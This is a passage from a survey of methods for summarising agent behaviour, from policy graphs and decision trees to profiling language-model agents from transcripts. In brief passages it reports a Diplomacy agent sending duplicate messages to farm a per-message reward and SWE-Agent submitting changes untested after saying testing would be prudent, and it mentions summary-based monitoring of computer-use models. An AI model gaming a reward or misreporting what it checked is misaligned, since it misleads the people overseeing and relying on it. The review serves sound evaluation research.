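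Bramblett and colleagues prove that the learned model approaches the true one as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the vocabulary can express the agent's capabilities. They also present a theorem that the learned model is correct as soon as the pessimistic and optimistic models agree, but another of their theorems also requires that every possible outcome has already appeared in every state. Without that condition, the two models could agree after a single trial in each state and both leave out a rare outcome. Agreement is therefore a sensible point to stop exploring new states, but it doesn't prove that the list of outcomes is complete.

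### What the tests found

One of the agents used GPT-4.1-mini to move through a 7 × 7 grid with a key, two locked doors and several lava tiles. Another, based on the SayCan system, used Llama 3.1 8B to choose actions for a simulated robot arm handling four blocks and a cup. A third used LAO*, a conventional planning algorithm, to move blocks.

| Agent | Instruction | What PCML found |
|---|---|---|
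| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Go to the north-west quarter | Succeeds 10% of the time; picks up a key and opens a door without needing to |
| GPT-4.1-mini in the grid | Get the blue key, which is in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west; fails when it starts near the key |
| SayCan robot arm | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time; picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
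| LAO* | Place block A | Always puts it on block C if C is clear, and otherwise on B |

Few users would think to ask whether an agent can pick up a key right next to it, but PCML found this failure without anyone having to suspect it. The language models are small and newer ones are much stronger, so the percentages mainly illustrate what the method can detect.

The researchers compared PCML with a version that chose capabilities at random. PCML's error was about 60% lower than the random version's for the grid agent and for an agent trained to cook in the game Overcooked, but only about 20% lower for the robot arm. The arm behaves so erratically that planning the tests carefully helps little. In a world of blocks, the random version matched PCML's error after using 19 times as many executions.

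The true models of these agents are unknown, so Bramblett and colleagues estimated the error by comparing the learned model's predictions with further runs of the agent. They first removed the rules under which an agent never achieved its intent. The error figures therefore don't measure how well PCML predicts what happens when an agent is certain to fail, which a cautious user would particularly want to know.

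The descriptions also name particular objects and places. An earlier version of the method replaced these with variables, as the 2022 algorithm does, but the resulting models predicted badly. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not others, even when the quarters had the same connections. A list for this kind of agent needs separate entries for cases a person would expect to be alike, so it may become too long to work as a summary.

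Another difficulty is distinguishing an agent's preferences from its real limits, which Bramblett and colleagues say remains an open problem. In the LAO* result, the agent could have put A on B when C was clear, but it never did.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

All these methods need someone to supply a vocabulary, and leaving out a concept affects them differently. If the method only allows for fixed results, the omission can lead to a false guarantee, as with the robot vacuum. If the method allows for uncertainty, the effect of the missing concept can look like chance. For example, the robot may clean the room whenever it starts with enough charge and fail whenever it doesn't. If the vocabulary leaves out the battery and 70% of the tests happen to start with enough charge, the model may give the robot a 70% chance of cleaning the room. Repeating the same mix of tests would make that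 estimate more precise without showing that the result depends on charge.

This may have affected the robot arm's result. The arm's vision system often mistakes the yellow block for the green one when they are close together. If the vocabulary doesn't record the distance between blocks, the 6% success rate depends partly on how the blocks happened to be arranged, and a user who spaces them out might see better results.

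A program can look for signs of a missing concept. *SkillWrapper* (2025) describes a system that starts with no vocabulary and invents a concept when the existing ones can't explain what it has observed. This can happen, for example, when a skill works in one run but fails in another that looked the same at the start. Two attempts to clean a room, one with a full battery and one with an empty battery, would look the same to a system with no concept of battery charge.

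*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) warns that large pretrained models, though convenient for judging whether a concept applies, often become less accurate in specialised settings. The paper's method also trains neural networks on recorded changes of state to detect each concept. This may improve the predictions, but users may not have a word for a concept that a network has learned. Someone should look at examples of each new concept and name it before it goes into a summary, or discard it if no name fits.

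### Having one model invent tasks for another

The methods described so far can find only capabilities that their vocabularies can express. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) take a much more open-ended approach in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*. One language model, called the scientist, invents tasks for another, called the subject, and the same model can play both roles.

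The scientist looks at a random sample of earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as code, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answer. It checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty. It then compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and drops it if it isn't interestingly different. The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

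With GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 different tasks in 25 groups, including logic puzzles, programming and the interpretation of legal texts. Each task cost about ten cents. The scientist then wrote a "Capability Report" that explains each group, highlights surprising results and summarises the subject's strengths and weaknesses. The report is much easier to read than a list of preconditions, and it covers subjects for which nobody has written a vocabulary.

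The list may still be incomplete, however, since about 20% of proposed tasks were new even after 5,000 rounds. The results also depend on the scientist, the model that invents the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 did this for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, with many more creative and interdisciplinary ones. The scientist's standard for what is interesting limits the report much as a vocabulary limits a capability model, but this limit is harder to see because nobody has written it down.

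Lu and colleagues asked people to check the tasks and scores. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgement (F1 of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less so on very difficult tasks, and they were slightly too high overall.

Two examples in the paper show how hard it is to score invented tasks. In one, GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in its answer, which the researchers present as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already capitalised the word, so a literal search for "dog" would have found nothing to replace. In the other, they praise GPT-4o's spatial reasoning for identifying an object as a square pyramid, although the side view had a rectangle under the triangle, which a plain pyramid wouldn't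 have. GPT-4o also gave the height as both 3 and 5 units.

Readers of a Capability Report should look at the tasks behind any claim that matters. Each task in these experiments was a single exchange of text, so the results don't show what a model can do over a long series of actions. Lu and colleagues recommend using their system alongside existing tests. One way would be to have a scientist model suggest intents nobody had considered, then measure how often the agent achieves them in a simulator.

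## Reducing the policy to a small graph, set of rules or causal model

A simplified copy of the policy can show what a capability model leaves out, such as the order in which the agent usually does things. The copy has to be small enough to read in full, so whoever makes it must ignore some differences between states.

### Drawing the policy as a graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph. Each node is a group of states that the agent treats alike. Each arrow gives the probability that the agent's next action will take it from one group to another. The method needs the policy, a collection of recorded steps, and the agent's value function, which estimates the total reward the agent can expect from each state.

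1. The method discards any recorded step in which the current policy would have acted differently, since the recordings may come from training.
2. It groups the remaining states by the agent's action.
3. For each yes-or-no feature in each group, it calculates how much the expected reward depends on that feature.
4. It splits the group with the highest score, using the feature responsible, and repeats this until no score is above a threshold.
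5. It counts the steps between groups. If 30 of the 100 recorded steps from one group lead to another, the arrow between them gets 30%.

The score in the third step is the size of

I = (q₀ − q₁) √(p₀ p₁)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the average expected rewards of the states in which the feature is false and true, and p₀ and p₁ are the shares of those states in the group. The square root is at most 0.5, and it shrinks as a feature becomes rarer. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used, a feature true in half the states causes a split if it changes the expected reward by more than 2, but a feature true in 1% of the states has to change it by more than about 10. The method can therefore leave rare dangerous states in the same node as routine ones.

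Topin and Veloso tested the method on invented production tasks, in which an agent makes items out of other items. The tasks had between 32 and about a billion states, and the number of nodes in the graph grew more slowly than the number of items. One node covered every state in which the agent had items 2 and 3, and the agent always made item 1 in those states.

To predict several steps ahead, a reader follows the arrows and multiplies their probabilities. This assumes that the agent's next node depends only on its current one. The predictions were consistently correct when actions had fixed results, but when results varied, accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps increased.

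Graphing each agent separately can mislead people about how the team behaves. Boggess and colleagues, who used such graphs as the baseline in their summary study, point out that each agent's most likely path may not be part of the team's most likely joint behaviour. For example, two robots might each take the left corridor in 60% of runs, but both take it in only 20%.

### A four-node graph of the Zelda-like game

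Suppose an agent plays 100 games with different layouts, and we group the states by whether Link has the key and whether Ganon is alive. The numbers are invented.

| Node | Games that reach it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No key, Ganon alive | 100 | Gets the key (80%) or defeats Ganon (20%) |
| Key, Ganon alive | 80 | Defeats Ganon (90%) or walks into him and loses (10%) |
| No key, Ganon defeated | 20 | Gets the key (100%) |
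| Key, Ganon defeated | 92 | Escapes (100%) |

This graph doesn't show which keys the agent presses within each node. Topin and Veloso's method would produce more nodes, because it never groups states in which the agent presses different keys.

Suppose we merge the two middle nodes into one called "one job done". All 100 games reach it, and the agent then finishes the other job in 92% of them and loses in 8%. Readers can no longer see that the agent lost only in games where it fetched the key first. The merged graph still gives the correct success rate, 92%, so comparing that figure with the agent's real results wouldn't reveal the omission.

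In games where the same action can have different results, an arrow also combines the agent's choices with luck. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) separates the two by giving one probability for each action the agent might take and another for each result of that action.

### How CAPS labels nodes and chooses the size

A graph is hard to use if people can't recognise the situations its nodes represent. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) labels the nodes in the user's terms. The user writes short statements, such as "the car is moving fast", and marks which of them can't be true together. CAPS also records up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour.

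CAPS groups the states with an algorithm called CLTree, which scatters artificial data points evenly among the recorded ones and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. Regions with mostly recorded points become clusters, and each cluster becomes a node in the graph. The data include the agent's action and expected reward, so states that look alike can end up in different clusters. Cutting the tree at a higher level merges clusters and gives a smaller graph.

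CAPS chooses the height at which this total is lowest:

value error + action entropy + α × number of nodes

The value error is the average squared gap between a node's expected reward and the figure its arrows predict. The formula leaves out the reward for the step itself, so even a perfect graph would have some error in a game that gives a reward at every step. The action entropy measures how mixed the agent's actions are within a node, and is zero if the agent always takes the same action there. The designer sets α, the penalty for each node.

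Suppose the two errors add up to 1.5 for a graph with 5 nodes and 0.8 for one with 12. If α is 0.05, the totals are 1.75 and 1.40, so CAPS picks the larger graph. If α is 0.2, the totals are 2.5 and 3.2, so it picks the smaller one. The "optimal" size therefore depends on α, which someone has to choose.

CAPS includes a statement in a node's label if it is true in more than a set share of the node's states. It uses "or" to join statements that can't both be true. For other statements, it uses "and" if they are strongly correlated and "or" if they aren't. The correlation rule can go wrong when two statements are true in every state. "And" would be correct, but the statements don't vary, so they have no correlation to measure.

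The threshold lets CAPS label nodes that a stricter method can't. In a game about balancing a pole on a cart, Hayes and Shah's method found no description for one node, while CAPS described the pole as standing up and gave the cart's possible positions and directions. But the threshold also allows a CAPS label to be false for some of the states in its node.

### What the CAPS user studies measured

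McCalmon and colleagues report that people who had a CAPS graph interpreted the agent correctly 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the next best method. The game was Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out on the right. At each step, the agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast.

The 2022 paper reports 120 participants, all Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, but its results table lists 163 responses, and Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) report 163 workers in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. Each participant saw a picture of the car and either one of three graphs or no graph. Those with a graph first chose the node that matched the picture. The researchers then told them the right node and asked what the agent would do next. An interpretation counted as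 "correct" only if both answers were right.

| Graph | Responses | Right node | Right action | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Abstract policy graph | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Earlier method by Zahavy and colleagues, with pictures | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The figures of 80% and 10% come from only the 20 slowest responses for each graph. Over all responses, they are 70% and 16%.

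The first question, which asked participants to match a picture to a node, was unfair to the baselines because only the CAPS graph described its nodes in words. Topin and Veloso's method records which feature values define each node, so the researchers could have used statements such as "on the left slope" as features and printed them on that graph too. Without labels, only one of 39 people found the right node.

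The second question is a better comparison because everyone knew the right node by then. People using the CAPS graph still did much better, with 87% correct against 47%, so it probably was easier to use. But the graphs differed in their nodes, layout and labels, so the study can't show which of these helped. Testing the CAPS graph with and without its labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

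The researchers also used only three pictures, all from the same run. People without a graph got 3% right, far below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that most people wouldn't expect the agent's actions in these pictures. A graph may help less when an agent behaves as people expect.

In a second study, Liu and colleagues added two numbers to each node, the expected number of steps to the goal and the probability of failure. Students could then ask what would happen if the agent acted differently. According to the abstract, 68.2% became more confident that they understood the agent, but the paper's tables show 21 of 44 (48%) for Mountain Car and 15 of 51 (29%) for a simpler grid game. There was no comparison group, so some students might have become more confident just by spending time with the game.

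### Decision trees and lists of rules

Decision trees are a more common way to copy a policy than graphs. Saulières counts 17 works that use trees and nine that use graphs. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule, such as "if Link has no key, go to the key", so a tree with 100 leaves is equivalent to a list of 100 rules.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for training decision trees to copy an agent's actions. VIPER trains a first tree, lets it play, and records what the agent would have done in the states the tree reached. It then trains a new tree on all the data and repeats. The extra rounds matter because a small mistake can take the tree into states that the agent never visits. VIPER also uses Q-values to concentrate on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. According to *Optimal Decision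 Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), this makes the trees much smaller, though still not the best possible for their size.

Accurate decision trees can be too large to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) reports that its trees chose the same action as the neural networks controlling simulated drones 97.9% of the time. But each drone's tree had about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. These trees are useful for automatic safety checks, which don't require anyone to read them.

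*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) presents a decision tree with 100 leaves that matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. A larger model isn't always more accurate, as a combination of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total matched the agent only 63.3% of the time. The paper also shows the top three levels of the 100-leaf tree on their own, which is a practical compromise if the caption states what share of the agent's decisions those levels account for.

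Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a large tree and cut it down. Their most successful method removes the branches that the tree uses least, runs it again, and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. These are some of the results for a simulated lunar lander:

| Leaves | Reward compared with the original agent's |
|---|---|
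| 1,024 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 63.9% |

The rewards varied greatly from one landing to another, so some of these rises and falls are probably due to chance. In the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the tree shrank from eight leaves to six without performing worse.

Reward is a poor measure of how well a tree describes an agent. In another version of the lander, Ringer and Tokic's tree averaged 233 points while the agent it was copying averaged 149. The tree may control the lander better, but it must have behaved differently from the agent. Cutting rarely used branches can also remove the agent's response to an emergency without affecting the average reward, if emergencies are rare enough.

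When a program searches for a small decision tree that performs well, the tree it finds may also fail to describe the user's agent, because the search doesn't have to reproduce any particular agent's choices. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) reports one such tree that was 38 times smaller than a tree made to represent a given policy.

There is also little evidence about how well people understand these trees. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticised earlier work for calling trees interpretable without testing them on people, and Ringer and Tokic still use the number of leaves as their measure. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a computer can always list the rules behind one decision, but that people can't work through a deep tree. *Interpret Policies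 in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes a test in which 30 people trained in reinforcement learning used a tree to work out its next move in Ms. Pac-Man. The test measured whether people could read the tree, not whether they understood the agent, which the tree had outperformed.

### Changing the agent's actions to find causes

In the four-node graph, the agent lost only when it fetched the key first. This doesn't prove that fighting first would have prevented those losses, because the agent may fight first only when Ganon is easy to approach. Testing this would require making the agent fight first in layouts where it normally wouldn't.

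Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, interfere with an agent in a similar way, though with much smaller changes. They add a random amount to each of the agent's actions before it takes effect and record the run and its total reward. They then learn a model with just two variables, a cause Z and the reward Y:

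Y = αZ + b + noise

One function reduces all the states and actions in a run to one number, Z. Another reduces all the random changes to the actions to one shift in Z. Training adjusts both functions until the small model responds to a shift in Z as the real system responds to the changes in its actions. Z is a sum with one term for each variable at each moment, so the researchers can draw it as a heat map. The map shows, for example, that a certain arm position at a certain time tends to go with a high reward.

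They tried the method on agents that swing a pendulum upright and try to keep it there. One agent did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another often let the pendulum tip over and then swung it all the way round to recover. The model showed that pushing harder in the opposite direction near the end would have increased the reward. A graph learned only by watching the agent could show the pendulum tipping over, but it couldn't show what a different push would have done.

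Some of the findings can be made without changing the robot's actions. In simulated table tennis, the robot had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outside edge of the table or bounced near the net. The robot's actions don't affect how a ball arrives, and the researchers supported this finding by looking at where 400 missed balls had gone. They also found that rewards were high when the arm swung back before the ball arrived and low when it swung forward too early, a finding that makes more use of the method.

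The method needs a lot of data. For each agent, Kekić and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of random changes and ran each set 100 times, for a total of 10 million runs. This took about 150 processor-core hours for a pendulum agent and 3,400 for table tennis, so the method is practical only in a simulator. They kept the changes small enough to preserve the agent's main behaviour, so the results give little information about completely different strategies. You can also add a small amount to a motor command but not to a keystroke, so an agent like the one that plays Link would need another kind of change.

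Kekić and colleagues prove that, for one class of systems, the reduction that exactly matches the effects of every possible change is unique except for its scale and starting point. Real experiments cover only a limited range of changes, and the researchers suspect that infinitely many reductions could then satisfy their basic training objective. They therefore add a further constraint on Z, which helped in their tests. A user should still check a surprising heat map against new runs.

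Zhang, Mueller and Papenhausen, in *CausalXRL*, look for causes in a strategy game without changing the agent's actions. They estimate how each feature affects every other, such as how the number of barracks affects the number of heavy enemy units, while adjusting statistically for the remaining features. The graph uses terms that players know, so it is easier to read than a heat map. But the adjustment covers only the features they include, so if something else affects both barracks and enemy units, the graph may show one causing the other when it doesn't.

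## Summarising language-model agents from large collections of transcripts

Most of the methods described so far need a short list of actions, a simulator or the agent's Q-values, but people who study language-model agents often have only transcripts. An agent may have a tool that runs any command a programmer could type, so nobody could list all the agent's possible actions. A transcript also doesn't give the expected reward of commands the agent didn't choose, so HIGHLIGHTS would have no scores to rank moments by.

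Transcripts have the advantage of already being in words, so nobody has to caption them. They also include the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted, although this may not match what it then did.

Researchers usually convert the transcripts to one format, label what happens at each step, and count the labels to build a profile of the agent. They keep the passage each label is based on so that a reader can check the label.

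### Putting the transcripts into one format

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, converted the logs of three agents that repair software into a series of triples:

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here *t* is a thought the agent wrote, *a* is the action it took next, and *r* is the result, such as the output of a test. Two of the agents already kept these parts separate. For the third, the researchers wrote a program that finds tool names and treats the text before each one as the thought.

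The researchers took 40 runs of each agent and compared about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring parts by hand. If the agent wrote that it needed to see where a function was used and then searched for that function, the thought and the action matched. If a test failed and the agent's next thought was that it had fixed the bug, they marked this as a misinterpretation. Thoughts and actions rarely conflicted, but conflicts were strongly associated with failure or higher cost. An agent may write that it will run the tests and then not run them, so a summariser should look to the actions and results for evidence of what the agent did.

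Zhao and colleagues cut their collection from 345,667 runs to 213,796, removing, among others, 21,820 runs with fewer than five usable steps and 2,162 runs by teams of agents. They then took at most 30 runs for each combination of model, type of task and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and gives it standing instructions). The final sample had 27,803 runs. The largest of the 21 benchmarks had supplied 65,915 runs, but only 90 of them remained in the sample.

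This stops one benchmark from dominating the results, but it can also distort how common a behaviour appears. Where Zhao and colleagues knew the outcomes, they balanced successful and failed runs. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time, and checks its work in 80% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. It checks its work in 76% of all runs, but in only 60% of a sample split evenly between successes and failures. Estimating what an agent usually does therefore requires weighting the runs by their real proportions.

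### Labelling what happens at each step

Bouzenia and Pradel sorted actions into eight kinds, such as exploring files, writing a fix and running tests, and 8.3% of the actions fitted none of them. These categories suit software repair. Gao and colleagues wanted a vocabulary for any language-model agent, so they built a taxonomy called Act-ONOMY from 565 sentences describing what agents do, taken from 20 research papers. Its three levels contain 10 actions, 46 sub-actions and 120 narrower categories called leaves. For example, "planning" contains "decompose task", which contains "decompose into subtasks".

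Their tool uses a language model to pick out short passages from each turn and label them at all three levels. For unclear cases, the model checks a library of examples people have already settled. It can propose a new sub-action or leaf if none fits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the papers may emphasise what agents are designed to do and leave out small habits that appear only in transcripts.

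To find out whether people would apply the labels in the same way, they used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two labellers agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance. Two people chose the same action for 85.9% of 90 transcript passages. They would have agreed on about 24% by chance, so κ is 0.81. Agreement was much lower for the finer labels.

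| Level | Two people | Three language models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.79 |
| 46 sub-actions | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.56–0.64 |
| 120 leaves | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.27–0.33 |

(The middle column uses a version of kappa for more than two labellers, and each column covers a different set of passages.)

The models agreed with each other on leaf labels far more than the two people did, but they may make the same mistakes. The comparison also covered only passages that all three models had picked out. Gao and colleagues report higher agreement between two people elsewhere, 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions, but they measured it on 20 sentences from research papers, which are probably easier to label than transcripts. A summary can therefore reasonably give percentages for the ten actions, while leaf labels are better used for finding passages to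 read.

### Building a profile from the labels

Gao and colleagues profiled 100 runs of each of three agents, two of which, HyperAgent and SWE-Agent, repair software. Reasoning made up 24.0% of HyperAgent's labels and 15.7% of SWE-Agent's. Carrying out actions made up 17.3% of HyperAgent's labels and 29.5% of SWE-Agent's.

HyperAgent's profile describes only failed attempts, because none of the 100 tasks in its sample is on the list of tasks it solved. The profile therefore doesn't establish that HyperAgent generally thinks more and does less. The third agent, AG2, had a high share of evaluation (13.6%), but it was solving maths problems and had been instructed to verify answers.

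The profiles were stable when the researchers drew new samples from the same runs. They measured the difference between profiles with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical profiles. Two separate sets of 25 runs by the same agent typically differed by 0.06 to 0.07, while different agents differed by 0.15 to 0.24. So 25 runs seem to be enough to estimate the mix of actions on one set of tasks. The test can't show whether the mix would be similar on other tasks.

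Percentages also don't show the order of events. In one failed run, SWE-Agent wrote that it would be prudent to test its changes, noted that it couldn't run the server it needed, and submitted the changes untested. The labels made this sequence easy to find, and the quotations let a reader confirm it without trusting the labels. The researchers then checked 16 failed runs and 16 successful ones, and found the same pattern in four of the failures and one of the successes. A difference that large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so it is too early to call the pattern a warning sign of failure.

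### Separating the model from its task and harness

A user who plans to put a model into a new harness needs to know which habits will come with it. Zhao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Act-ONOMY, tried to isolate these habits. They turned the step labels into 211 measurements of each run, such as how often planning follows evaluation and how much reasoning happens early on. A standard word-counting program supplied another 107, such as the share of words that are "we". For each measurement *y*, they fitted

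y = μ + α(task) + β(harness) + γ(model) + e

where μ is a baseline, the next three terms are the effects of the task, the harness and the model, and *e* is whatever remains. They then subtracted the task and harness effects.

Suppose harness X asks for a plan at every step and harness Y doesn't. Models that have run in both state a plan 20 percentage points more often under X. Model A has run only under X and plans in 60% of its steps, while model B has run only under Y and plans in 35%. Subtracting 20 points from A's figure reduces the gap from 25 points to 5. The calculation needs models that have used more than one harness, and Zhao and colleagues dropped any harness that had run only one model. The calculation also assumes that a harness affects every model equally. If X's instructions add 40 points for one model and nothing for another, a correction of 20 is wrong for both.

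The remaining measurements had to pass three tests:

- **Stability.** The researchers split each model's runs on one type of task in half at random. The averages of the two halves had to correlate at 0.7 or more, after a correction for the smaller samples.
- **Consistency across tasks.** Models that scored high on one type of task had to tend to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
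- **Differences between models.** The model had to account for at least 10% of the remaining variation between runs.

Of the 318 measurements, 179 passed the first test, 118 of those passed the second, and 79 passed all three. The third test's threshold is low. Differences between models accounted for only 49% of the variation in the strongest measurement, the use of "we", and for less than a quarter in 27 of the 31 surviving measurements based on step labels. These habits can therefore help predict a model's average over many runs, but they are a poor guide to its next run.

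### What the six traits measure

Zhao and colleagues then used factor analysis to look for groups of measurements that rise and fall together, and found six traits. The first two come from step labels and the other four from word counts.

| Trait | What a high-scoring model does | High | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | Says what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | GPT-5.1, o4-mini |
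| Deliberate | Analyses what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Nano |
| Talkative | Writes in full sentences, whatever their number | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | GPT-5 Codex models |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | Qwen3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words like "great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | GPT-5.6, Kimi K3 |
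| Absolutist | Uses many words like "no", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | Most models are near the average |

The names can mislead readers. A manager who reads that one model is the most "responsible" might give it more access, even though the score mostly reflects polite and cooperative wording. A label such as "uses cooperative language" would be safer in a summary.

For the first two traits, the problem is unreliable labelling. The researchers compared the labels from their model, GPT-OSS-120B, with one person's labels on 56 steps from eight runs. Overall agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.30, and it was worse for the two actions that matter most to these traits, at 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B labelled 22 steps as planning, while the person labelled 11. The three tests can't detect labelling errors that are consistent. If the labelling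 model mistakes a certain phrase for planning, it will probably do so every time, and an agent that often uses the phrase will appear to plan consistently.

The transcript may also omit some of the reasoning. OpenAI doesn't release the full reasoning of models such as o3, which may partly explain why almost every OpenAI model scores below average on planfulness. It can't be the only reason, because GPT-4.1 also scores low and doesn't reason at length before it answers. Still, the planfulness score reflects only the plans that researchers can see.

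The traits don't depend much on any one type of task. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, leaving out a different type each time, planful and deliberate barely changed. Absolutist was the least stable and changed considerably when they left out the software-engineering tasks.

More planful models succeeded more often (r = 0.38). This correlation doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that planfulness directly aids success, because newer models are also more planful (r = 0.42) and may succeed more often for many other reasons. The success rates also don't account for the difficulty of each model's tasks.

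Asking the models about themselves wouldn't have given the same results. Their answers to a standard personality questionnaire had almost no relation to the traits. For example, the correlation between extraversion and the energetic trait was 0.07.

### Letting a model propose the patterns

A fixed list of labels won't reveal a behaviour that nobody put on the list. Yan and colleagues therefore had language models read Diplomacy games from different stages of their agent's training and propose patterns. One model shortened each record from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and then merged the summaries from each stage. Another read the merged summaries and produced the 14 claims discussed earlier. The design follows *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, in which Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues use layers of summaries to watch for misuse of models that operate a computer. They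 describe the technique as early research.

Yan and colleagues' second method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a language model's internal activity into many separate features. They ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less active during the agent's training. One feature responded to mentions of Napoleon. A language model then grouped related features, combining Napoleon, royal titles and talk of empire into one pattern in which the agent plays an emperor. The summaries had not included this pattern, but they did show the agent becoming more hostile to Germany.

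Yan and colleagues tested single features as they did the other claims, by asking language models which of two passages came later in training. Knowing the claim significantly improved the models' answers for 45% of single features, a lower share than for the groups but higher than for the summariser's claims.

The choice of passages weakens this test. For a claim that royal titles become more common, the late passage came from a place where the agent used royal titles, while the early passage was random. A judge could get the right answer by picking the passage with royal titles, even if the agent had used them just as often early on. The test shows that a judge can recognise the behaviour, but not that the behaviour changed. The correlations with training stage that the researchers used to select the features are better evidence of change. The researchers also tried choosing both passages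 at random, and claims from features then improved accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 8 in the main design.

In the test with people, seven of the 12 claims from features improved accuracy. People gave only about eight answers with each claim shown, so these individual results are very uncertain. A claim about foreign languages made people less accurate, partly because several pairs of passages contained no foreign text.

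A simple count provided stronger evidence for one pattern. During training, the agent received a small reward for each message it sent, and one feature showed it sending duplicate messages. The researchers then noticed that it also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Text searches confirmed both behaviours.

Yan and colleagues also added ten of the proposed behaviours to the instructions of an untrained agent. Its average score was 38.20 over ten games without the additions and 43.65 over ten games with them. They report p = 0.006, but their published averages and spreads give about 0.06 for groups of ten. Even a clear improvement would show only that the behaviours are good strategy, not that the trained agent had adopted them.

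### Checking proposed patterns against the runs

Users of Transluce's tool Docent can start with an open question and then measure the behaviours they find. *Analysis Plans* describes a procedure in which a model reads each transcript separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers by cause. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the final report cites every run behind each claim. Transluce recommends measuring how common a behaviour is by refining the behaviour's description into a detailed procedure that a model can apply to all the runs.

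The best claims from such a search are ones that a program can verify. The website of 3Blue1Brown, a maths video channel, describes an example from Transluce's work in which the newer version of a coding agent scored 6.5 percentage points lower on a benchmark than the older one. Docent traced the drop to time-outs, whose rate was 49% for the newer version and 29% for the older. Anyone with the records can count the time-outs without relying on the model that suggested them as the cause.

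Another way to check summaries is to see whether they improve a prediction. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, had a model summarise past runs under four headings: the goal, what the agent explored, what it edited, and the path it took. They instructed the model to describe only what it could observe and not to judge whether the agent had succeeded. They then used the summaries to train a system that estimates a new agent's score on a whole benchmark from 10% of the tasks. Its average error was 4.1 percentage points, lower than that of methods that used only past passes and failures. Corrupting the summaries made the estimates worse.

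The summaries evidently contained useful information, but some of it may have been about whether the agent succeeded, because Duan and colleagues gave the summarising model the correct fix alongside the agent's own. They did this to help the model identify the relevant files. Someone who wants a description of behaviour alone would do better to leave the correct fix out.

### Following one very long run

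When a single run fills hundreds of pages, a reader needs an overview before comparing it with others. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool for producing such overviews and apply it to a run of nearly 13 million tokens. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, received a research question from an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write its own paper. A main agent launched 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens.

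Transect puts the run on a timeline with one position for each output of the main agent. Some information, such as token counts, the launch of each sub-agent and messages from the human operator, comes directly from the record. A language model adds the rest by giving each of the 580 outputs one label from a fixed list. Merging neighbouring outputs with the same label divided the run into 129 phases.

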